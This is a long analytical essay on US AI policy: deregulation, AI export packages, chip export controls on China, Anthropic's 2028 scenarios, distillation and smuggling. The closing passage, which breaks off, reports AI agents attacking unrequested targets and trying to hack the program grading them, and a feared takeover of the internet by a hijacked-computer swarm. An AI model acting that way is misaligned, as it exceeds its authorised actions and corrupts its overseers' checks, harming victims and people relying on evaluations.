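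According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen wants big AI companies and start-ups to build as fast and aggressively as they can, and open-source AI to spread without barriers. He thinks governments should help companies manage risks but must not let the big ones use exaggerated fears to win protection from competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted this plan to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance". He called it the strategy that Ronald Reagan used to win the Cold War. The comparison doesn't fit very well, because Reagan relied on military spending and strict limits on selling technology to the Soviet bloc, both of which are forms of government intervention.

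Andreessen also argues that competition will spread the benefits of AI. The owner of a new technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, and so lowers the price until everybody can afford it. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and used the money to develop cheaper cars. By 2023, Microsoft and Google were offering chatbots for free.

This argument is good, but it is stronger on products than on power. Millions of people can use the same chatbot while one company decides who gets the next model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A secret police force also still has its prisons and guns when it buys the same model as everyone else.

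He argues against banning AI on the grounds that it consists of mathematics and code, so it will be everywhere, like air, and only a totalitarian government that watched every computer could stop it. This creates a more awkward problem, because if nobody can stop AI from spreading, nobody can keep it from China, and an American lead won't last long however hard the companies work for it. His supporters can reply that frontier models need huge numbers of chips, which are easier to control than code. That is true, but it also means a government could slow frontier AI without watching every computer.

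### From an essay to federal policy

A month after the essay appeared, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) reported Andreessen's observation that these conversations change once China comes up. They had changed a great deal by January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, as saying that R1 proved Trump right and that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same.

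The Action Plan followed in July. It told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to speed up permits for data centres and chip factories. It also ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden, in case they overburdened AI companies.

The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also targets state laws. Agencies that fund AI must consider how a state regulates AI, and give less where its rules might make the funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission must check whether state AI laws interfere with its work. The plan accepts that states may pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation, but federal officials judge which laws qualify when they make funding decisions.

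Companies also fought state laws. In 2024 Andreessen's firm funded a website to warn Californians that SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour AI and opposes policies that it believes would help China.

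The plan still gives the government plenty to do. It acknowledges that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and sets up a military research programme on the problem. It requires federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls. Andreessen would probably accept most of this, since he wanted government and industry to work together on defence.

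Unlike Aschenbrenner, the administration defines winning the AI race in terms of market share. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that machines will soon match people at almost everything "a distraction" that events had effectively disproved. For Sacks, America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, models and software. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Competition for market share has no defined end, so the leader never reaches a point at which it can safely slow down.

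### Selling the whole stack

Biden had tried to protect the American lead mainly by restricting who could buy advanced chips. In January 2025 his administration proposed limits on chip sales to much of the world, which angered allies. Trump withdrew them and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes this as a shift from restriction to active promotion.

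The main instrument is an export programme that Trump ordered in July 2025. Under the order, companies offer foreign buyers complete AI packages and the government supports the sales with loans, guarantees and technical help, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). The Department of Commerce opened the bidding in spring 2026. In its *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), an official argued that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies.

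Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* sets out the rules for bids. Each group of companies must offer five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care. The hardware normally meets the requirement for American content if at least 51 percent of its value comes from the United States. Foreign companies may join unless they are based in China or under Chinese control. A bid is stronger if it targets a country that might otherwise buy from China. Winners get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and help finding federal finance.

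In November 2026 the US Department of Commerce chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, from 78 applications. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that being chosen brings government support but no contract. The department calls the approved packages the "menu" that American officials will offer abroad. A second route, due to open on 30 November, will let companies form a group around a particular deal and supply only the layers the customer wants.

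The Wall Street Journal called the companies "national champions", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. Andreessen had warned against a government-protected cartel. The thirty-three groups are not a cartel, but faster export licences are a privilege that companies receiving them will want to keep.

### What each step would have to do

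Neither Andreessen nor the administration sets out the whole mechanism in one place, but it seems to go like this:

1. Fewer rules let companies build and sell AI sooner.
2. Faster growth attracts investors and customers.
3. Their money pays for chips and research.
4. Ordinary firms, public agencies and the armed forces adopt the results.
5. America's lead over China grows.
6. Other countries come to depend on American systems.

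The evidence that removing rules will speed up American companies is thin. When the administration wrote the plan, it still had to ask businesses which federal regulations were in their way. American companies had already built their lead under the old rules, so deregulation can't explain that lead, though new rules could reduce it. Chinese companies work under strict content rules but remain within about eight months of the frontier. DeepSeek's founder blamed the American chip embargo for holding his company back.

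The parts of the plan that deal with power plant permits and the grid may do more for the frontier companies than the parts that deal with AI. A company with the money and chips for a new data centre still can't run the centre without electricity, and the White House says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

The best-supported part of the mechanism is that money buys computing power. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, raised about $2 billion in total from investors and its stock market listing. In July 2025, The American Mind's *How America Can Get the Edge in AI* compared an American cluster that was growing to 200,000 advanced chips with DeepSeek's, which probably had between 10,000 and 50,000. However, investors provided much of the money in advance, so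 this evidence doesn't show that ordinary customers can pay for the next generation of models.

The lead is also small for the money. If American companies can spend several times as much and still finish only about eight months ahead, then either the last few months are very expensive or the followers are copying a lot. The plan may make copying easier, because it encourages companies to publish open-weight models, which Chinese companies can download. There are good reasons to encourage this, since start-ups and researchers can use such models freely, and models that become global standards would give America influence. But the plan doesn't set out how to trade the widest use against the longest lead.

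The export programme has barely begun, so it is too early to know whether it will make other countries dependent on America. A foreign government can also mix its suppliers, as some companies already do. According to ChinAI, Perplexity offers its American subscribers a model from China's Moonshot AI. A ministry in Brazil could buy American chips and run the Chinese model Qwen on them. America could then refuse to sell it more chips but couldn't take away the model.

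Buyers also try to avoid dependence. When the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, it showed every foreign customer that they could suddenly lose access to an American supplier. That gave other countries a reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve.

### Invention and adoption

A frontier company can grow enormously while most businesses work as they did before. Its revenue may come from a few heavy users, such as software developers, and its spending on chips does not show whether a hospital uses AI well. The Action Plan names "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organisations, as the main obstacle to getting the full benefit of AI.

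The plan attributes slow adoption to distrust, poor understanding and complex rules, but also to a lack of clear standards for managing risk. This last cause fits badly with the plan's support for deregulation. A hospital may not buy software if it doesn't know who is liable when the software misreads a scan, so some rules could speed up adoption. The plan calls for the government's standards institute to help write national standards for fields such as health care and farming.

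Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* gives a reason to think that adoption will matter more than invention. Ding argues that technologies like electricity and the computer shift the balance of power by spreading through the whole economy, and that the country that spreads them best gains the most. The usual account is that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but America pulled ahead because its factories widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, which they could do because the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Ding found that more than ten such technologies took decades to spread.

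An invented example shows why this might matter more than the lead. Suppose that g is how much AI raises output in the firms that use it well, and a is the share of the economy that those firms make up. The gain to the whole economy is roughly

a × g.

If the leading country's models raise output by 10 percent in a fifth of its economy, its total output rises by 2 percent. A rival with slightly worse models, which raise output by 8 percent, gains the same 2 percent if they reach a quarter of its economy, and 3.2 percent if they reach two-fifths.

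Ding's theory supports much of the American programme. If he is right, the government should help small firms to use AI, train people who can install and repair it, and remove rules that stop useful products from reaching customers. The plan includes some of this, such as promoting open models among small and medium-sized businesses. But the theory gives no reason to rush to build the most advanced models. A lead of a few months will hardly matter if AI takes thirty years to spread, and a serious accident could make hospitals and governments wary of it for much longer than the few months gained. Rushing is easier to defend if AI soon speeds up AI research.

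China's main AI policy looks more like Ding's advice than like the race Americans describe. The "AI+" initiative, named after the "Internet+" policy of 2015, aims to get AI used across industries. According to Transformer, its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems, and the initiative doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. In its latest five-year plan, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI.

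It is less clear that China is good at adoption. Ding writes in ChinAI that the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing is half the American share, even though China has giant cloud companies such as Alibaba. He calls this a "diffusion deficit". Cloud use is a reasonable guide to AI adoption, since many firms will get their AI over the cloud, but an office worker can use a chatbot on her phone without her employer reorganising anything. AI+ is also an attempt to fix this weakness, and it may work.

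The essay in The American Mind, a conservative magazine, takes the opposite view of China. It warns that America could invent AI and China could be the one to use it, because a centralised regime can push the technology into surveillance and planning while American law and divided authority get in the way. The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different users. China's police have adopted facial recognition quickly, but that doesn't mean a furniture factory in Hunan has adopted AI. If Ding is right about the factories, China could use AI very effectively for repression while gaining less from it economically.

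### A story that suited the companies

Critics of the programme argue that companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it served their interests. American fears of losing began in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build human-level AI. He said his company needed billions in public money to keep up, but one official later concluded that he had been making a sales pitch.

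Facebook used competition with China as an argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. A photographer captured his private notes for a congressional hearing that year. In the notes, quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, he planned to answer calls to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese firms. In 2021 an industry lobby group argued that new competition laws threatened national security, and twelve former security officials made a similar argument in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

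Other companies wanted government contracts. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells data and software for AI, warned Congress that China was outspending America, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its advice to the government on the Action Plan, including in its argument for looser copyright rules on training data.

People have also cited the same threat to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials pointed to China when they restricted chip sales, and Nvidia points to China when it asks to sell more chips. The threat alone is therefore not enough to determine which policy a government should choose.

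Some of the lobbyists' claims about China were wrong. Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg said in 2019 that nobody would break up Chinese companies, but China later fined Alibaba and Tencent in a campaign against monopolies. It has also passed data protection laws, while America still has no general federal privacy law. Although these laws don't protect anyone from the Chinese state, they show that Chinese companies face restrictions and that domestic rules don't automatically let foreign companies take over a market.

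An interested party can still be right, and nearly everyone in this debate has an interest. Andreessen acknowledges in his essay that his firm invests in AI companies. He also divides the people who want AI regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "Bootleggers", after the two groups that supported Prohibition, and accepts that their motives don't settle whether they are right. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation that has worked on catastrophic risks, gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims carefully, and some of the companies' claims hold up fairly well.

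Zuckerberg's is one of them, because Chinese firms did come to lead in facial recognition. But police contracts helped them gain that lead, and dropping a consent rule would not have given American companies the same advantage. To compete equally, American companies might have needed access to police video of people who had never agreed to it, which would have brought the country closer to the Chinese-style surveillance it was meant to be protected from.

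Transformer's evidence about AI+ also has limits. It counts against the idea that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, especially since Beijing has not moved to gather the country's chips into one project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build human-level AI, and the government could change its mind once a company gets close. The evidence also has little bearing on the race that Sacks describes, because China clearly wants to sell AI abroad, and Huawei is expanding in Europe and Latin America.

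Talk of an AI race may help to create one. At an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line about dominance made things harder for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is only one person's account, but it is plausible, because an official in Beijing who proposes caution now has to explain why China should be careful while America seeks dominance.

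### Would it reduce repression inside China?

Andreessen begins with Chinese surveillance, but it is hard to see how his plan would reduce it. The Chinese government blocks its citizens from using the leading American models, so a better one won't help a dissident in Chengdu unless she can bypass the block. Chinese companies would earn less if they lost every foreign customer, but the police who watch her would still buy from them.

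A larger lead in AI might indirectly make people in authoritarian states freer, by putting pressure on their governments. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei proposed that democracies build AI quickly together and deny their rivals the chips to keep up. Autocracies could then either become more democratic and share in the economic benefits or face a coalition with a much stronger army. Few other versions of the acceleration argument explain how a lead could have this effect.

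The bargain could work with China only if the benefits were so large that its rulers would risk losing power to get them, and if China couldn't develop its own version for many years. A lead of eight months is far too short. Rulers who felt cornered might also tighten control at home, and those who believed they would lose their freedom or their lives under democracy would have little reason to accept the offer, however large the benefits. The bargain has a better chance with smaller autocracies, which can't build frontier models.

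The more modest defence of the programme is that it protects people outside China. A richer and better-armed group of democracies could resist Chinese pressure even if nothing changed in Xinjiang. Andreessen's own conclusion is closer to this, since he wants to stop the Chinese vision from displacing the Western way of life. Defending free countries is a serious reason to want a lead, but people who support acceleration for the sake of Chinese dissidents need a different one.

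The programme's effect on people in other authoritarian countries depends largely on the terms of sale. The Action Plan offers American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and the Gulf monarchies that signed the first big deals are not democracies. The export programme considers how buyers will use the technology, and in November 2026 the government moved to stop restricted users from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An American seller could therefore refuse to supply a secret police force, or insist on conditions. But the programme favours bids for countries that might otherwise buy from China, and the easiest way for their governments to avoid unwelcome conditions is to turn to Huawei.

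## Whether to sell advanced chips to China

American officials who want the world to run on American technology have to decide whether that includes China. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, has lobbied for years to sell there, while Anthropic wants the government to stop China from getting such chips. Both companies say America must stay ahead in AI. Their dispute is awkward for the argument that freer markets would help America do so, because Nvidia wants that freedom in order to supply China.

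### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the main changes were to judge chips by performance density, roughly their computing power for their size, and to extend the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop chips reaching China indirectly.

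Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 too by requiring a licence. The requirement led to a $5.5 billion charge for Nvidia, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The administration let H20 sales resume that summer, and in December Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more capable chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January 2026: shipments to China could not exceed half of what went to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff.

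The Chinese government then held up the sales. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the approved buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Huamani and Rugaber (2026) reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 880,000 H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Nvidia finally sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, while about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland.

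The policy changed again in November. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to affairs, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling. While he was away, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China and did not explain why. Huang returned after 11 days with Trump's help. The Commerce Department had meanwhile issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips abroad. In early December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed to attach three more measures to the annual defence bill:

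- The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling China its Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking machines that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell to China.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so these measures will probably become law. But they don't end the argument, much of which is now about how old a chip must be before China can buy it. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that sales of older chips need no further limits. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has suggested that China could buy Blackwells in two or three years, when they are no longer the best chips.

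### The case for selling

Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that America must not repeat the mistake it made with 5G, the mobile technology in which Huawei became a major supplier. IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake* summarises his reasoning that if American companies can't sell in China, Huawei gets a protected home market where it can improve its chips, establish its own standards and then compete abroad. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) adds the argument that Chinese customers who buy American chips will come to depend on them. Developers who have written software for Nvidia's chips would need time and money to move it to Huawei's, so they have a reason to keep buying from Nvidia.

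The administration has used similar arguments. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The sales also fit David Sacks's definition of winning, since a Chinese company that trains its models on Nvidia chips uses part of the American stack. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's push for chip independence by selling it the H200, and to protect the American lead by withholding newer chips.

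Another argument for selling is that Chinese customers help to pay for American research, but Nvidia can evidently pay for its research without them. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, yet when the company reported 73 percent growth in early 2026, it had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China.

The claim that selling Nvidia chips to China would slow Huawei depends on whether Huawei's sales are limited by demand or by production. Nvidia can take customers from Huawei if demand is the limit, but if Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, it will sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Production seems to be the limit at present. Anthropic points out that Chinese manufacturers can't get the most advanced machines for printing circuits and can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

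If Huawei is short of chips, selling Nvidia's chips to China could help Huawei abroad. Anthropic expects Chinese companies to use American chips at home and export the older Chinese chips they no longer need. Huang predicts almost the opposite, that keeping Nvidia out of China will make Huawei stronger in foreign markets. He could be right later, if Huawei learns to make many more chips and needs somewhere to sell them.

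China also has to accept becoming dependent on American chips, and it has shown little sign of doing so. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China will build its own chip industry whatever America sells, and that American chips would only help it in the meantime, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). The H200s waiting in Hong Kong support his view. Chinese officials reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they all had to pass through the United States. The officials had also watched Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again within months. Louis-Vincent Gave, a financier, compared Nvidia's strategy to a drug dealer's, but China has been told openly that the aim is to make it dependent.

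### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic argues that AI models have improved for more than a decade mainly because companies used more compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train and that one frontier model could need millions by 2030. Anthropic adds that a company with more chips can find better methods by running more experiments, so clever engineering can't fully replace chips.

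Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which expects Huawei to produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese models are nevertheless only slightly behind American ones, which Anthropic attributes to China's talented researchers and to two ways around export controls. Chinese companies smuggle or rent American chips, and they copy American models through distillation. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 depend on whether governments close these routes.

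| | Governments close the loopholes | Governments leave them open |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| China's access to American chips | Smuggling and renting become much harder | Companies buy, smuggle and rent them |
| Foreign markets | American AI dominates outside a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, above all in poorer countries |
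| Hacking | Defenders in democracies reduce China's access to their networks | Chinese military hackers get into more critical systems |

To reach the first scenario, Anthropic wants stricter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, more money for enforcement and a law that makes distillation attacks clearly illegal. It also wants American AI companies to share information about these attacks with each other and the government. It supports the administration's export programme.

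Anthropic is much closer to the acceleration argument on building AI than on selling it. It accepts that Chinese companies would buy more American chips in a free market, which is why it wants the government to intervene.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The evidence of smuggling is strong, though nobody knows the exact amount. Huang himself told the Senate that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

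Epoch AI, a research group, makes one estimate of the total number of smuggled chips from those that disappear from legitimate supply chains, and another from those that dealers sell inside China. Every successfully smuggled chip must appear in both groups, so each estimate is a check on the other. One of Epoch's leads is Bloomberg reporting that suggested Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Huang says that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China.

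Renting advanced chips abroad matters more for China than smuggling them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, train their main models on American chips in South-East Asia. American law then covered chip sales but not the use of chips over the internet. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute and smuggling another 7 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

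These figures allow a rough test of Anthropic's promised lead. If China loses a share s of its compute, and its compute grows by a factor of g each year, the loss sets it back by

12 × ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln g months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Cutting off all rented and smuggled chips would remove about 40 percent. If China's compute doubles every year, that costs it about nine months, and if it triples, about six. Added to the present lead of roughly eight months, this gives 14 to 17 months, which is within Anthropic's range.

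But this assumes that enforcement is perfect and that a delay in getting chips delays model development by the same amount. If Chinese companies replaced or hid half of the lost compute, the delay would shrink to between two and four months. Anthropic's lower figure is therefore plausible if governments enforce the rules well. A lead of 24 months would need something more, such as AI research that speeds up wherever there are more chips, or a large reduction in distillation.

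The November rule will show how much enforcement can achieve. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs permission to provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power from advanced American chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that amount equals about 750 H100s or H200s, or 3 percent of the number of chips GPT-4 required. Chinese companies could still rent smaller groups of chips in separate data centres. These groups would be useful for serving customers but poorly suited to training a frontier model.

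The US rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive in court. The American law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department had previously told companies its rules did not cover renting out computing power. The department had also supported a bill to give it this authority, but Congress has not passed it. CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that Nvidia now says it would back such a law.

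### Distillation campaigns

Chip controls don't prevent a Chinese company from learning from American models. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around the limits on who may use a model, then collecting its answers in bulk to train their own.

Anthropic supports its claim with statements from China. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation attacks a "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher said that companies use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own data. OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice too. This is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from it. That matters because Anthropic relies on distillation to explain why China has stayed close with so few chips.

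Jeffrey Ding doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain about Chinese companies copying Claude. In ChinAI, he notes that it recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books. The settlement is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it has no bearing on whether Chinese companies copy Claude. His other objection, which has more to do with policy, refers to an essay by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, on how Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt AI developers in America. A badly written law might restrict a start-up that has permission to train a small model on a larger one's answers.

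Distillation could also cancel part of what American companies gain by building faster. Anthropic replies that Chinese companies need a minimum number of chips to copy models well, so chip controls should hinder distillation too.

### Ding's objections

Ding calls Anthropic's paper "dogma", and his most important objection is to its timeline. He has heard since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and Ding treats the new date of 2028 as another postponement. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic expects transformative AI to "have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with Amodei's earlier dates.

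But Ding's broader point doesn't depend on whether Anthropic moved the date. Controls bring benefits early, while China is short of chips, but many of their drawbacks come later, if China develops its own advanced chips and reorganises its supply chains so that future controls can't affect them. If AI transforms the economy and the armed forces by 2028, America might accept those drawbacks. If that takes ten years or more, as Ding expects from the history of earlier technologies, America could use up its leverage before that leverage matters most.

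Ding only briefly addresses the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. If it does, a chip shortage in 2027 could set China back by far more than a year. He is right that nobody should treat this speedup as certain, but a government doesn't have to be certain to worry about it. His argument would be stronger if he said how likely he thinks it is.

He also objects that Anthropic offers only two futures. Anthropic presents them as hypothetical, but each combines several outcomes that might not occur together. The controls might work until 2028 but leave China with a strong chip industry by 2035. Or American models might be 18 months ahead while most of Africa and Latin America still chooses cheaper Chinese ones. Ding says other scenarios are more likely, but he doesn't develop any.

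The idea of two separate camps also describes the chip trade poorly. An Alibaba model may be trained on American models' answers, using American chips in Malaysia. Anthropic could answer that this is what it wants to stop. Ding's objection is stronger against the claim that separate American and Chinese systems already exist than against a policy meant to separate them.

Anthropic expects China to be more willing to discuss safety when America is far ahead. Ding's last objection is that tighter chip controls will make cooperation harder, especially if governments later want to use the chips themselves to verify an agreement. Beijing threatened countermeasures after the November rule, days before the two governments were due to hold their first official talks on AI safety. But Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen that week, and China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. The immediate damage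 seems to have been small, but China could still retaliate by restricting the minerals that American industry needs.

### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei reportedly makes only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, which seems to conflict with a forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites the forecast, in which foreign companies' share falls from 34 percent to 21 percent.

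Both can be true, because the second figure is a share of a much smaller market. Suppose Nvidia makes 100 units of computing power in a year and Huawei makes 4. If only one of Nvidia's units reaches mainland China, Huawei has 80 percent of that market, and Chinese companies are still severely short of chips. The forecast also leaves out the American chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

Huawei also trails Nvidia in chip quality. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's latest chip is still behind one that Nvidia released in 2022. Feith also cites an estimate that puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent, lower than Anthropic's figure for 2026. Feith and Anthropic both favour strict controls, and these forecasts rely partly on published plans,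 which Huawei could beat or fail to meet.

Anthropic uses its figures to argue that the controls won't produce a Chinese rival. But Huawei's output can grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output tripled in a year while Huawei's share dropped from 4 percent to 2 percent, Huawei's output would have grown by 50 percent. China could become much less dependent on American chips while falling further behind in total compute.

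It is harder to tell whether the controls caused this progress. Anthropic replies that China started its big programmes to build a chip industry years before 2022, so it would have pursued independence anyway. That is true, but it doesn't show how fast China would have moved without the controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that the 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, and that China has since made real progress on its own supply chain. When the November rule came out, shares in the Chinese AI companies Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent at their lowest, while shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 percent. Investors seem to have believed both that the rule would hurt Chinese AI and that it would help Chinese chipmakers. One day's trading is weak evidence, although these investors had money at stake.

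Controls on chipmaking machines may therefore be the most effective. If Huawei can't produce enough chips, denying it better machines limits what it can do with its protected market, so the Match Act may matter more in the long run than the AI Overwatch Act. It would also cost allies money, since the Dutch company ASML expects to earn about a fifth of its revenue in China this year.

### Who makes money from each policy

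Nvidia has the clearest commercial interest in selling to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, and in 2025 the company led a lobbying campaign against a bill that would have given American customers priority for its chips. In December 2026, under pressure from Congress, Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. Nvidia also announced that it would require some foreign data centres to use software that tracks its chips. A few months earlier, an industry group it belongs to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

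Anthropic would also benefit from the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese companies that charge less, and having fewer chips would make it harder for those companies to improve their models or serve more customers. A law against distillation would protect Anthropic's main product. If Nvidia could sell less in China, American AI companies might also be able to buy more chips.

Other parties have interests as well. The US government collects a quarter of the value of the H200s it lets through. Huawei and SMIC gain customers when Washington keeps Nvidia out. Anthropic quotes Chinese AI executives who say the controls hurt them. It dismisses Chinese officials who call the controls futile, on the grounds that they may hope to influence American policy. But the executives want American chips and might exaggerate too. Ding has no comparable business interest, though he has written a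 book that argues for slow diffusion and is naturally inclined to defend it. He says many of the people best able to criticise Anthropic already work there or would like to.

### How soon, and by what means

Most of the dispute depends on two questions. One is how soon AI will change the balance of power. Someone who expects this by 2028 should accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a lead now, while someone who expects it in 2040 should worry much more about that industry.

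The other question is whether China is easier to restrain by making it dependent on American chips or by denying it them. The recent evidence favours denial, at least for the next few years. Chinese officials have turned down some of the chips that would have made China more dependent, while Chinese companies have gone to great trouble and expense to get the ones America won't sell them, which suggests that those chips matter. Ding's warning about the longer term still stands, and stricter controls on chipmaking machines are at best a partial answer to it.

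Neither selling advanced chips to China nor withholding them would do much for people whom authoritarian governments already watch, because police surveillance needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model. Even in Anthropic's better scenario, Chinese companies still have customers in a small group of autocracies, where governments have the most use for tools of repression.

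## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

Dario Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China partly to give American companies a longer lead, which they could use to work on safety. The acceleration argument assumes that these companies have no time to spare, because a democracy that slows down will lose to rivals that don't. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei's proposal set off a public dispute about this assumption, and several people tried to quantify it.

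### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models had become better at building the next models. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

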